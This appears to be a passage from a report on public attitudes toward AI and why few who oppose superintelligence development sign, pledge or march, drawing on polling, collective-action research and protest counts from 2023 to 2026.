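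Young adults use AI a great deal, but many dislike it. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey found that 53 percent of that age group had a negative view of AI, compared with 32 percent of people aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

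YouGov's result in May and June conflicts slightly with the finding that the youngest adults are unusually negative about AI. It found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older people. But YouGov's younger group includes people in their thirties and early forties, who may feel differently from those in their twenties. The finding about the youngest adults is therefore still fairly well supported, but it may not apply to everyone under 45.

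In the Annenberg survey, 34 percent of heavy AI users were negative about AI, compared with 47 percent of light users and 46 percent of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

### Other countries

Americans are more negative about AI than most other people. In 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup study, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that worry was high in Western countries.

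In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, the French polling company Ipsos found a similar pattern, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans think AI's current effect on society is mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive.

Older reviews also found concern in the English-speaking countries that researchers study most. Brookings, an American think tank, described a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Americans and Britons in the database tended to be more concerned than optimistic. *What does the public think about AI?* found the evidence on attitudes more mixed and advised caution in applying its findings to other parts of the world.

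This caution matters for petitions that anyone in the world can sign. People in a country that is excited about AI may be much less willing to give up its benefits, so the finding that 64 percent of American adults opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe does not show that more than five billion people worldwide agree.

International surveys mostly ask how people feel about AI in general, so people in more hopeful countries could be just as afraid of extinction as people elsewhere. People can feel both hope and fear about AI, as many AI researchers do. To compare fear of extinction between countries, a pollster would have to ask random samples in each country the same question about it.

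Even that would not show how much the issue matters to people. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reported that adults in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most important problem.

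## Why most people who agree with a cause do not take part

Far more Americans tell pollsters that they oppose superintelligence than have signed anything against it, and most political causes have a similar gap. Social scientists once thought that people protest because they feel unjustly treated. By the 1970s critics had pointed out that "grievances abound while protest does not", as *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) puts it. Researchers then began to ask why some aggrieved people act while most don't.

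### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political goals are public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to achieve them. A treaty that prevented human extinction would protect a bus driver who went to work instead of marching for it. A self-interested person therefore has a reason to leave the effort to others, which economists call free riding. If everyone reasons this way, nobody acts, even though they would all be better off acting together.

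Let *b* be what the goal is worth to Ruth, *p* the amount by which her presence raises the chance of success, *c* the cost of going and *s* any benefit she gets only by going. Self-interest tells her to march if

*p* × *b* + *s* > *c*.

Suppose a treaty is worth £1 million to a supporter, her presence raises its chances by one in 100 million, and the train fare and lost wages come to £150. Her expected benefit from attending is one penny, far less than the cost. One person usually makes less difference in a large group than in a small one, so Olson expected large groups to have more trouble organising.

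If Ruth values the survival of eight billion other people as much as her own, *p* × *b* rises from a penny to about £80 million. Few people do such sums, but Olson's argument is clearly weaker for a moral cause than for a wage claim, and he was mainly explaining lasting organisations such as trade unions and lobbies.

Olson's own solution was the selective incentive, a benefit that only participants receive (the *s* in the formula). *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, gives the example of Cesar Chavez, who set up a credit union and a consumer cooperative to draw farm workers into his movement. The chapter also counts the company of other activists and the satisfaction of doing right as incentives, and reports that these tend to matter more than material rewards. But if moral satisfaction counts as an incentive, the theory can explain almost any participation,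 because one can always assume that the participants found it satisfying enough.

*How group identification helps to overcome the dilemma of collective action* (Klandermans, 2002) looks instead at whether people see themselves as part of a group. A teacher who identifies strongly with her union will ask what "we" should do about a strike, and may never work out what she would gain by not taking part. People who fear superintelligence seldom have a shared identity like this. Some employees of AI companies may even have conflicting loyalties, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans say union members can when deciding whether to strike against their own company.

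Researchers have also asked people why they did not take part. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 people to leave their homes temporarily. Residents formed an organisation to keep the plant closed and monitor the clean-up, but only 13 percent of those who agreed with these aims took part. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland counted the other 87 percent as free riders.

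*Micromobilization* lists their reasons for not taking part, which do not fit the free-rider label very well. Twenty-six percent did not know that the organisation existed, and another 8 percent said that nobody had invited them. Family and personal matters kept 18 percent away. Only 5 percent said that others could do the job, which is the reason closest to Olson's theory. Some free riders may have given a more respectable excuse, but people who had never heard of the organisation could not have been deliberately relying on it.

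### From sympathy to the street

In a 1987 paper, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema worked out where a movement loses its sympathisers. They studied an October 1983 demonstration in The Hague against deploying cruise missiles in the Netherlands. They interviewed residents of a town near Amsterdam and divided participation into four steps. A resident had to sympathise with the cause, be reached by an appeal to take part, want to go, and then actually go.

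| Step | Share of all residents | Share of those at the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 74% | |
| Were reached by an appeal | 59% | 80% |
| Were motivated to go | 10% | 17% |
| Went | 4% | 40% |

The largest group of sympathisers who stayed away, about half of all residents, had heard the appeal but did not want to go. More publicity alone would not have brought them to The Hague. Those who went needed to know other people who were going and to believe that the demonstration would have some effect. It was enough to think that it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if they did not expect it to stop the missiles. Some people wanted to go but were kept at home by illness or work.

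Klandermans and Oegema interviewed a little over a hundred people, so the 4 percent who demonstrated were about five people. But the demonstration drew around 550,000 people in a country of some 14 million, also about 4 percent. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) note that everyone in the study who took part had been reached by the organisers. Five marchers are weak evidence for a general rule, though the answers from Three Mile Island also support it.

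This was one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history, yet about 70 of every 74 sympathisers did not attend. A protest can therefore be a great success by the usual standards even when nearly all of the movement's supporters stay away. If the 64 percent of American adults who opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe turned out at the same rate, about nine million would march. AI campaigners have no reason to expect that many, because the Dutch were resisting a particular decision by their own government and had a network of local peace groups that churches had helped to build.

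Movements lose people even when they ask only for a signature. For *Why Social-Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate*, Oegema and Klandermans (1994) interviewed 224 people in four communities about a national petition against the same missiles, in May 1985 and again in November. Of those who intended to sign, 18.2 percent later changed their minds, according to *Micromobilization*. Of the rest, 14.8 percent never signed, although they had not changed their minds. About 70 of every 100 people who meant to sign did so, compared with 40 of every 100 who were motivated to go to The Hague.

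Oegema and Klandermans found that people tended to change their minds about signing if they had been only moderately willing at first and felt that those around them were becoming less supportive. People who stayed willing but didn't sign tended to face practical obstacles and have indifferent friends and relatives.

### How one person can change a turnout

Many people will act only if enough others do. Granovetter (1978) modelled this mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. For example, if ten colleagues have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first will sign a sheet with no names on it, and the others will follow one by one as the number of names reaches their thresholds. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, voting and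 leaving a boring lecture.

Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before joining in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one person, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. A newspaper might report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

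The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

An evenly spaced set of thresholds is unusual, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When the thresholds were all close to the average, no more than about six of the 100 people rioted. As he spread them out, the number rose slowly until the standard deviation, a measure of spread, reached about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100. The average person was no keener to riot than before, but there were now enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

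Chance has a similar effect. Suppose a city's residents have evenly spread thresholds, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city may produce many.

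Friends can also affect whether someone joins. A man who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined would stay out if only 48 had and he counted everyone equally. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends have joined, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, his weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins.

Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A march against superintelligence may fill a square in one city and draw a handful of people in another even though residents of the two cities hold almost the same opinions.

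The model explains surprises after the event better than it predicts them, because researchers rarely know people's thresholds. It also assumes that people can watch the crowd grow before they decide. Ruth must buy her train ticket before she sees the march, so she has to guess how many others will come. A public total of pledges could help her guess, if she trusts it. The collapse from 100 rioters to one happens only if nobody is willing to join a lone rioter. If twenty people will march whatever anyone else does, losing one of them usually matters little.

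### Recruitment through friends

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to register Black voters in Mississippi. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project, called Freedom Summer, began. The sociologist Doug McAdam later used the original application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but never showed up.

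Everyone in the comparison had cared enough to apply. Those who went belonged to more organisations than those who did not, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. They were also unusually free to go. According to *Micromobilization*, only 22 percent of the volunteers had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers on their summer break. Two percent of the volunteers were parents.

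McAdam could not assign friends to applicants at random, so part of the link may exist because committed people make friends in the movement. But his result fits research on much less dangerous protests. In *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, Van Laer (2017) collected data on 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate march. According to Boulianne's (2025) summary, ties to organisations and ties to other people both predicted willingness to go, but only the personal ties predicted who turned up.

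Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, likewise treat being asked by someone you know as a key reason for taking part. They surveyed more than 7,000 participants in 48 demonstrations, so their data can show how many participants had been asked, but not how many people were asked by a friend and stayed at home.

Close friends often know the same people, which limits their reach as recruiters. Simonson, Block and colleagues (2024) studied the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that weak ties, such as those between acquaintances, and ties between people from different social groups helped a small protest grow into a national movement. This need not contradict McAdam. Acquaintances can carry news of a protest into new circles, while close friends may be better at getting a hesitant person to a dangerous or tiring event. In an American study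 that Boulianne cites, the internet was the most important way for protesters to hear about demonstrations.

People also choose whom to recruit. J-PAL's *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA* describes an experiment in which Democrats could encourage others to email Congress about the climate. They were more likely to encourage others when they thought they would influence people who leaned Democratic. If AI campaigners rely on supporters to pass on a petition, it may circulate mostly among people with similar politics, even if its text is neutral.

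### Does signing replace further action?

Critics use the word "slacktivism" for token support that takes little effort and may replace more effective action. Psychologists can argue that signing a petition makes people either more or less likely to take further action. People who sign may think of themselves as supporters and want to act like it, or they may feel that they have done their share.

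In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested whether showing support for a cause publicly or privately affects how much people later give to it. In one experiment, at a Canadian university shortly before Remembrance Day, some passers-by received a free poppy to wear in public, some received one privately in an envelope, and some received nothing. Further along the corridor, someone asked them all to donate to veterans. Those who had received a poppy privately gave about 86 cents on average, those who wore one gave about 34 cents, and those with no poppy gave about 15 cents.

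The researchers found the same difference between public and private support in other experiments, in which people signed petitions or joined Facebook groups. They think a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, which leaves them less reason to do more, whereas a private one reminds them of their own values. The difference was smaller for people who already felt closely connected to the cause.

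In the poppy experiment, people who wore a poppy gave no less than those who had none. Private support led to much more giving, while public support did not increase it much. The experiment therefore does not show that slacktivism does harm, although journalists often cite this work as proof that it does. It also measured gifts of small change a few minutes later, which take far less commitment than spending a Saturday marching.

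Other researchers have found effects in both directions. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh (2013) gave people the chance to sign an online petition about gun control and found that signers were more likely to donate to a related charity. Participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may have cared more from the start. In experiments by Sandy Schumann and Olivier Klein (2015), easy online actions made people less willing to take part offline, apparently because they felt they had already done something for their group. These experiments measured willingness, and people who are willing to take part do not always turn up, as the Dutch peace movement found.

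Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich (2014) studied the behaviour of more than a million people who had joined a Facebook campaign to stop the killing in Darfur. Over 99 percent never donated through it, and about 72 percent recruited nobody. Most members did nothing more on Facebook, but this doesn't show that joining stopped them, since many would never have donated anyway.

If only two in every hundred people who sign a petition would otherwise have marched, signing can keep at most those two at home. The petition would then reduce turnout overall only if it brought in fewer than two new marchers per hundred signers. Campaigners could test a petition's effect on turnout by randomly giving half the visitors to a website a petition followed by an invitation to march, giving the other half only the invitation, and comparing how many from each group turned up.

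### Petitions as a way of finding supporters

David Karpf, who studies online campaign groups, thinks critics are wrong to judge a petition by itself. In *Online Political Mobilization from the Advocacy Group's Perspective* (2010), he argued that mass emails to politicians do much the same job as the photocopied and faxed petitions before them, and that organisations use them as one tactic among many. A signature gives the organisation someone to contact and ask for a little more each time, such as a donation, a phone call to a politician or an evening at a local meeting.

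Organisers used petitions to find recruits long before email. In *Recruitment by Petition* (2016), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that a list of signatures can be valuable to organisers even when the authorities ignore the petition. From 1836 to 1844 the American House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery, but abolitionists kept collecting signatures. They learned from each list who in a town sympathised with them and might join a local society.

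Collecting signatures also changed the people who did it. Carpenter and Colin Moore (2014) found that women who carried antislavery petitions door to door gathered at least 50 percent more names than men who made the same request in the same places. Many of these women later became organisers in other campaigns, including the one for women's right to vote. They had learned to argue with strangers and got to know one another. Someone who fills in an online form at home gets none of that practice, so Carpenter and Moore's result supports recruiting canvassers more than it supports collecting signatures online.

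Karpf and Carpenter's reply to the critics holds only if organisers use the list of signers. Suppose a campaign has the email addresses of 100,000 signers, a quarter of them open an invitation to a march, and one in 50 of those, or 500 people, decides to go. If 40 percent of the 500 turn up, as in the Dutch study, the petition will have added 200 marchers. That is a tiny fraction of the signers, but it could be a large addition to a small march, especially if each of the 200 brought a friend.

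The value of a list of signatories also depends on who holds it. Ekō may be able to invite people who sign its petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration to its next campaign, on any subject, but the AI safety organisations behind the declaration cannot contact them unless they also agree to hear from other groups.

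## How many people have pledged, marched and contacted lawmakers

Going to a march can take a whole day and a long journey, so people rarely do it for a cause they care about only slightly. On December 5, 2026, 35 people came by coach from north Devon to a London march against AI, according to Royle (2026) in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. Their journey is better evidence of strong feeling than 35 online signatures would be, but it is not evidence that they fear extinction, because they came because a company wants to build a huge data centre near their town.

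### A march that depends on 100,000 pledges

MIRI hopes to organise a much bigger march in Washington, DC, to demand an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. People can pledge to join through the *March to Stop Superintelligence* page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI will set a date only if 100,000 people pledge, and it aims to give at least a month's notice. If too few people pledge, it will put its efforts into other strategies.

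MIRI's pledge is an assurance contract, like the one Max Tegmark offered to company employees. Suppose a nurse in Ohio would fly to Washington to join a crowd of 100,000, but not a crowd of 1,000. She wouldn't buy a ticket today, because she could easily end up almost alone. She can safely make the pledge, because it commits her only if 99,999 other people make it too.

The pledge is not binding, and people who sign it don't know when the march would be. One potential marcher complained online that even with 30 days' notice, they could attend on fewer than half the days in a year. If pledgers turned up at the same rate as the Dutch residents who wanted to attend the 1983 demonstration in The Hague, 100,000 pledges would produce a march of about 40,000 people.

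When the page's designer promoted it on an AI safety forum in early 2026, 711 people had pledged. The designer hoped to pass 1,000, which seemed like the lowest number that might start to convince visitors the march could happen. As of May 31, 2026, the date of the latest available count, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had signed up for updates.

MIRI therefore had about 1 percent of the 100,000 pledges it needs. The total rose by 345 in roughly four months, and at that rate it would take nearly a century to reach the target. But MIRI had not yet campaigned hard for the march, and the count is from before September, when warnings about extinction were widely reported.

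The wording may also have kept the total down. The page includes MIRI's belief that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. One reader supported the demand but put the chance of this below 50 percent, and did not want to march under a statement that seemed to present the belief as every marcher's view. The designer expected a march of 100,000 people to need a broader message.

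### Do small marches do harm?

MIRI set such a high threshold because it thinks marches are powerful when they are large but "can send the wrong message if they're small". A senator who sees forty people outside the Capitol may conclude that hardly anyone cares, while a crowd of 100,000 would show that politicians who talk about extinction have many supporters.

The designer also thought that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000. Either would require organisers to recruit far outside the AI safety community and ask famous people for favours, which they can't do often.

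Critics on the same forum replied that large protests often start small. Greta Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike for the climate alone. If nobody had joined her, most people would never have heard of the strike, so it was unlikely to have sent them the wrong message. Another critic pointed to Moscow in 2011, where 50,000 to 100,000 people came to the first big rally against electoral fraud, and perhaps twice as many came to the next after seeing that the first was safe. The designer answered that Moscow's first rally was already about as large as the march MIRI wants.

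Thunberg's example shows that a tiny protest can grow, but not how often this happens, because lone protesters whom nobody joins do not become famous. The point about harm is more convincing, because a march of forty people that no journalist covers can discourage only the people who see it. MIRI's concern applies more to a march that organisers advertise widely but few people attend.

### Protests about advanced AI

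PauseAI and the American group Stop the AI Race have organised most of the protests that focus on losing control of advanced AI.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand | Estimated size | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind's office | PauseAI UK | A pause in AI development | 2 | The organisers |
| February 28, 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly support a pause | More than 300 | The organisers |
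| March 21, 2026 | San Francisco, offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Stop the AI Race | Chief executives should promise to pause if their rivals do | "Dozens", or about 150 | A local television station; a speaker at the march |
| July 11, 2026 | San Francisco, offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | The same promise | Hundreds | A local reporter at the march |
| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce technology conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | A local television station |
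| November 21, 2026 | London | PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced systems until safeguards exist | Around 1,000 | Not stated |

The table leaves out protests without a published size. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) mentions protests in several countries on October 21, 2023, and another planned for November 1 at the Bletchley Park summit. These were probably small, since PauseAI UK's largest protest before the summer of 2025 drew fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

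Estimates of attendance at the London march of February 28 range from a few hundred to thousands. PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people took part. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gave the organisers' figure as up to 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer described marching with "thousands of other people". Another marcher guessed 300 and thought the true number was probably between 200 and 500. PauseAI's figure is the most believable because the group had a reason to announce a high number and still chose one near the bottom of the range.

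Counts also differed for the San Francisco protest in March. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported that dozens of people had gathered outside Anthropic. David Krueger, the researcher who had suggested the one-sentence statement on extinction, spoke at the protest and put the number of marchers at roughly 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (Krueger, 2026). Both counts could be right if people joined along the way.

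Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos* that hundreds of people joined the July march. Only about two dozen came to the Dreamforce rally ten weeks later, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Timing may explain the difference, since the march was on a Saturday and the rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work. Fading concern is an unlikely explanation because AI was getting far more press attention by the time of the rally.

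The figure for November 21 is the largest in the table and one of the least certain. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000 protesters but did not say who had counted them. Mills also reported that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. The march's purpose is clearer, because PauseAI UK had advertised it as a "March Against AI Extinction".

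PauseAI UK estimated in the first half of 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to roughly 700 by late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend. The group hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster, which would take almost six years if attendance kept doubling every seven months from 1,000. It thinks a serious AI accident could bring out that many people much sooner.

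The trend rests on a few rough counts, and the marchers did not all share the same concerns. Pull the Plug, a British group concerned with the harms of existing AI, helped to organise the February march. PauseAI UK thought the two groups had brought equal numbers, while another participant guessed from the online registrations that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many. On those estimates, PauseAI brought between 75 and 150 of the 300 marchers. If nearly everyone at the November march came because they were worried about extinction, the number marching for that reason grew much faster than total attendance.

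### Protests about jobs, data centres and Big Tech

Other AI protests have attracted crowds of similar size without making extinction their main subject.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand or complaint | Estimated size | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Virginia's state capital | Not stated | Opposition to new data centres | 200 | Not stated |
| March 3, 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI's office | None, as it was a spur-of-the-moment protest | Opposition to OpenAI's deal with the military | About three dozen | A technology news site |
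| October 20, 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI's office | Irreplaceable | A freeze on AI development so that Congress can regulate it | About two dozen | A public radio station |
| December 5, 2026 | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic control of AI | Hundreds | Reporters |

Platformer reported the protests of February and March. The October rally was part of a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If every city had drawn as many people as San Francisco, about 1,200 would have taken part. People from the climate movement, civil rights groups and trade unions founded Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the walkout. Its demand for a freeze resembles PauseAI's, but one sign at the rally raised a different concern, reading "Water For People,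 Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke, so the rally had some connection to the campaign against extinction.

The London march of December 5 was more clearly about harms other than extinction. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, and does not mention extinction. Royle spoke to marchers who objected to data centres, and heard from a student worried about finding work. Mills saw at least one slogan that could be about survival, "Stop AI before it stops us". Adding these hundreds of people to November's 1,000 would overstate how many had marched about existential risk.

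Organisers sometimes combine the causes on purpose. At the February march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they had "different concerns" but had all concluded that AI should slow down, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. At an assembly afterwards, three of the six people at one table worried mainly about extinction. One participant who feared extinction came away with mixed feelings because most of the speeches seemed like general complaints about technology companies. A broad coalition can therefore bring in new marchers but put off some people already worried about extinction.

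### Who came, and why

Organisers in San Francisco handed out leaflets and promoted the March protest in other ways, but Krueger thought that virtually everyone who came knew somebody else who was going. He compared it to a band's show at a local bar, where the audience is mostly friends and friends of friends, however good the posters look. This is only his impression, but it agrees with the research on personal ties and protest turnout.

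Krueger also thought that most of the marchers already believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and that many of them had not come to PauseAI's earlier protests. Afterwards, some marchers sat in Dolores Park, where the people enjoying the sunshine outnumbered those who had marched by hundreds. Drivers and passers-by had been friendly, and Krueger wondered how to get people like them to join in.

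A precise demand can help attract marchers. Before the July march, Stop the AI Race asked every AI chief executive to commit publicly to pausing the development of frontier AI if all the other laboratories did the same. Like MIRI's pledge, the request is conditional, so no company would have to stop alone, just as no marcher would have to travel to Washington for a tiny protest. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explained that he joined because of the demand's "elegance" and would have stayed away from a march with the general message that AI is bad.

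### Members, donations and messages to politicians

Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to support PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news reports about AI agents hacking companies and a widely publicised warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Joseph Miller, the group's director, recalled that only he and one other person attended its first protest in 2023.

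"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so if 1,000 people marched in November, at most 5 percent of those who signed up in September marched. The real share must be lower, because some of the marchers had supported PauseAI for years. Some of those who signed up may live far from London, or may have thought they were only joining a mailing list.

It is harder to raise money than to collect signatures. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI's international organisation could fund it only until the end of June 2026. The UK group's public appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals when a reader asked about its progress, enough to run the group for less than three weeks. PauseAI's French chapter had over a hundred paying members by the middle of the year. These figures predate the September surge, which may have brought in donors as well as signatures.

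The four Resistbot letters to politicians about superintelligence and AI regulation had a total of 4,065 signatures at their latest counts in September and October 2026. That is about four times as many as MIRI's pledge had in May, though one person may have signed several letters. Sending a prewritten letter takes little more effort than signing a petition.

PauseAI UK wants to ask more of its volunteers, with 20 in each parliamentary constituency emailing their member of Parliament and then attending a meeting together. The model is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. The United Kingdom has 650 constituencies, so the plan would take 13,000 people, more than ten times the reported turnout in November but less than a fifth of the number of signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence. PauseAI's first training conference, in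 June 2025, brought together about 60 volunteers from around the world.

### How many people agree for each one who acts

The AP-NORC poll found in September 2026 that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast. That would be about 171 million of the country's roughly 267 million adults, or roughly 2,400 people for each of the 71,390 signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence.

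This figure is only an order of magnitude. Let *A* be the number of American adults, *p* the share who hold the opinion, *N* the number of signatures and *u* the share of signers who are American adults. The number of Americans who agree for each American who signed is

*k* = (*p* × *A*) / (*u* × *N*).

The figure of 2,400 assumes that every signer is American (*u* = 1), but people anywhere in the world can sign. If half the signers are American, *k* doubles to about 4,800, and if a quarter are, it is about 9,600. The Future of Life Institute has also published a total of 134,015 signatures for the same statement. If that number is right and every signer is American, *k* falls to about 1,300. The true ratio is therefore probably between 1,000 and 10,000.

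The poll question also differs from the statement, since somebody can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a prohibition. But in the institute's own poll, 64 percent of American adults also opposed developing superintelligence until it is safe, so the ratio is the same for a question much closer to what people signed.

The gap is wider for acts that take more effort. MIRI's 1,056 pledges amount to one for every 162,000 Americans who think AI is moving too fast, even if all the pledgers are American. In Britain, 60 percent supported a worldwide ban on AI smarter than humans in a 2023 poll by ControlAI and YouGov, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*. That would be 33 million of the country's roughly 55 million adults, or 33,000 for each person who reportedly marched in November 2026. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the poll and the march. In the Dutch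 study, there was one marcher for every 18 or 19 sympathisers.

The gap is much smaller if we count only the people for whom AI is a priority. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, about 2 percent thought extinction from AI was likely and also put AI among their top two issues. If the same share of all American adults feel that way, that is about 5.3 million people, or 75 for each signature on the statement. That is still a large gap, but a campaigner looking for signers or marchers would do better to start with those 5 million than with the 171 million who think AI is moving too fast.

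## Whether signature counts influence governments and companies

Politicians see both the polls and the petitions, but they have to guess how many of the people counted would change their vote over AI. A signature total helps them estimate this a little, but a much smaller number of people who made a substantial effort can help more.

### How a careful official would read a count

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) explains why a leader might pay attention to a crowd. In the model, many people each know a little about whether a policy is good. The leader would like to pool what they know but can't ask them all. Protesting takes time and effort, so people with weak reasons stay at home. Turnout therefore carries information, and the leader changes the policy if turnout is high enough. Self-interested people have a reason to protest despite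 the free-rider problem, because their presence might change the leader's decision.

The signal is imperfect because some people with extreme views protest regardless of what they know, hoping to manipulate the leader. A sensible leader discounts them. If 300 committed activists come to every march about AI and 1,000 people turn up this time, only the other 700 tell the leader anything new. Apathetic people also weaken the signal, because they stay at home regardless of what they know and their knowledge never reaches the leader. In a later model, *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995), people can act for or against the status quo, and the leader also learns from those who do nothing.

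David Krueger thought most of the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 already believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. If he was right, then by this reasoning an official should have learned little from the march.

Lohmann's model is about acts that take effort. To compare them with an easy act like signing a petition, suppose that Ruth's member of Parliament (MP) in Leeds has 70,000 voters and believes that 5 percent of them care strongly about the danger from AI. A voter who cares strongly has a 20 percent chance of signing, and any other voter has a 5 percent chance. Visiting the MP's office takes an afternoon, so only 2 percent of those who care strongly do it, and 0.02 percent of the others.

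Bayes' rule shows how far each act should change the MP's view of the person who did it:

odds after the act = odds before the act × (chance that a strongly concerned voter does it / chance that another voter does it).

The odds that a voter cares strongly start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent. A signature multiplies those odds by 4, which raises the probability to about 17 percent. A visit multiplies the original odds by 100, which raises the probability to 84 percent. The MP should therefore assume that most visitors care strongly but most signers don't.

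The same assumptions show what the MP can learn from the totals.

| Act | Expected number if 5% care strongly | Expected number if 10% care strongly | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 4,025 | 4,550 | 13% |
| Visiting the office | 83 | 153 | 83% |

If the number of strongly concerned voters doubles, the petition grows by only 13 percent. One extra email from the organisers could have the same effect, so the MP can't tell which caused the increase. Visits nearly double, and that rise is harder to attribute to something other than greater concern.

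The petition still has far more strongly concerned voters than the waiting room, about 700 compared with 70, but the MP can't tell them apart from the more than 3,000 others who signed. The visitors are not a fair sample either, since Ruth can't come if she is driving a bus that afternoon.

### Official thresholds and what follows them

Some governments promise to respond to a petition once it reaches a certain size. The UK government replies in writing to petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, usually by explaining its existing policy. Petitions that reach 100,000 may be debated. Most of these debates take place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber, and they do not commit the government to anything.

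In 2019, 6.1 million people signed a petition asking the UK government to revoke Article 50. The petition received a government reply and a debate in Parliament, but the government refused to revoke Article 50.

An even larger share of the Dutch population signed the 1985 petition against cruise missiles that Oegema and Klandermans studied. Organisers collected about 3.7 million signatures in a country of some 14.5 million people and delivered them in late October. Less than a week later, the government decided to accept the missiles. It had announced the year before that its decision would depend on how many missiles the Soviet Union deployed, a condition that signatures could not meet.

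Other petitions seem to have succeeded. In 2015, more than 150,000 people signed the chef Jamie Oliver's petition for a tax on sugary drinks, and the government announced one the following March. But in the meantime its own public health agency had recommended higher prices for sugary products, and ministers also needed revenue. The petition may have made the tax easier to announce without being the reason for it.

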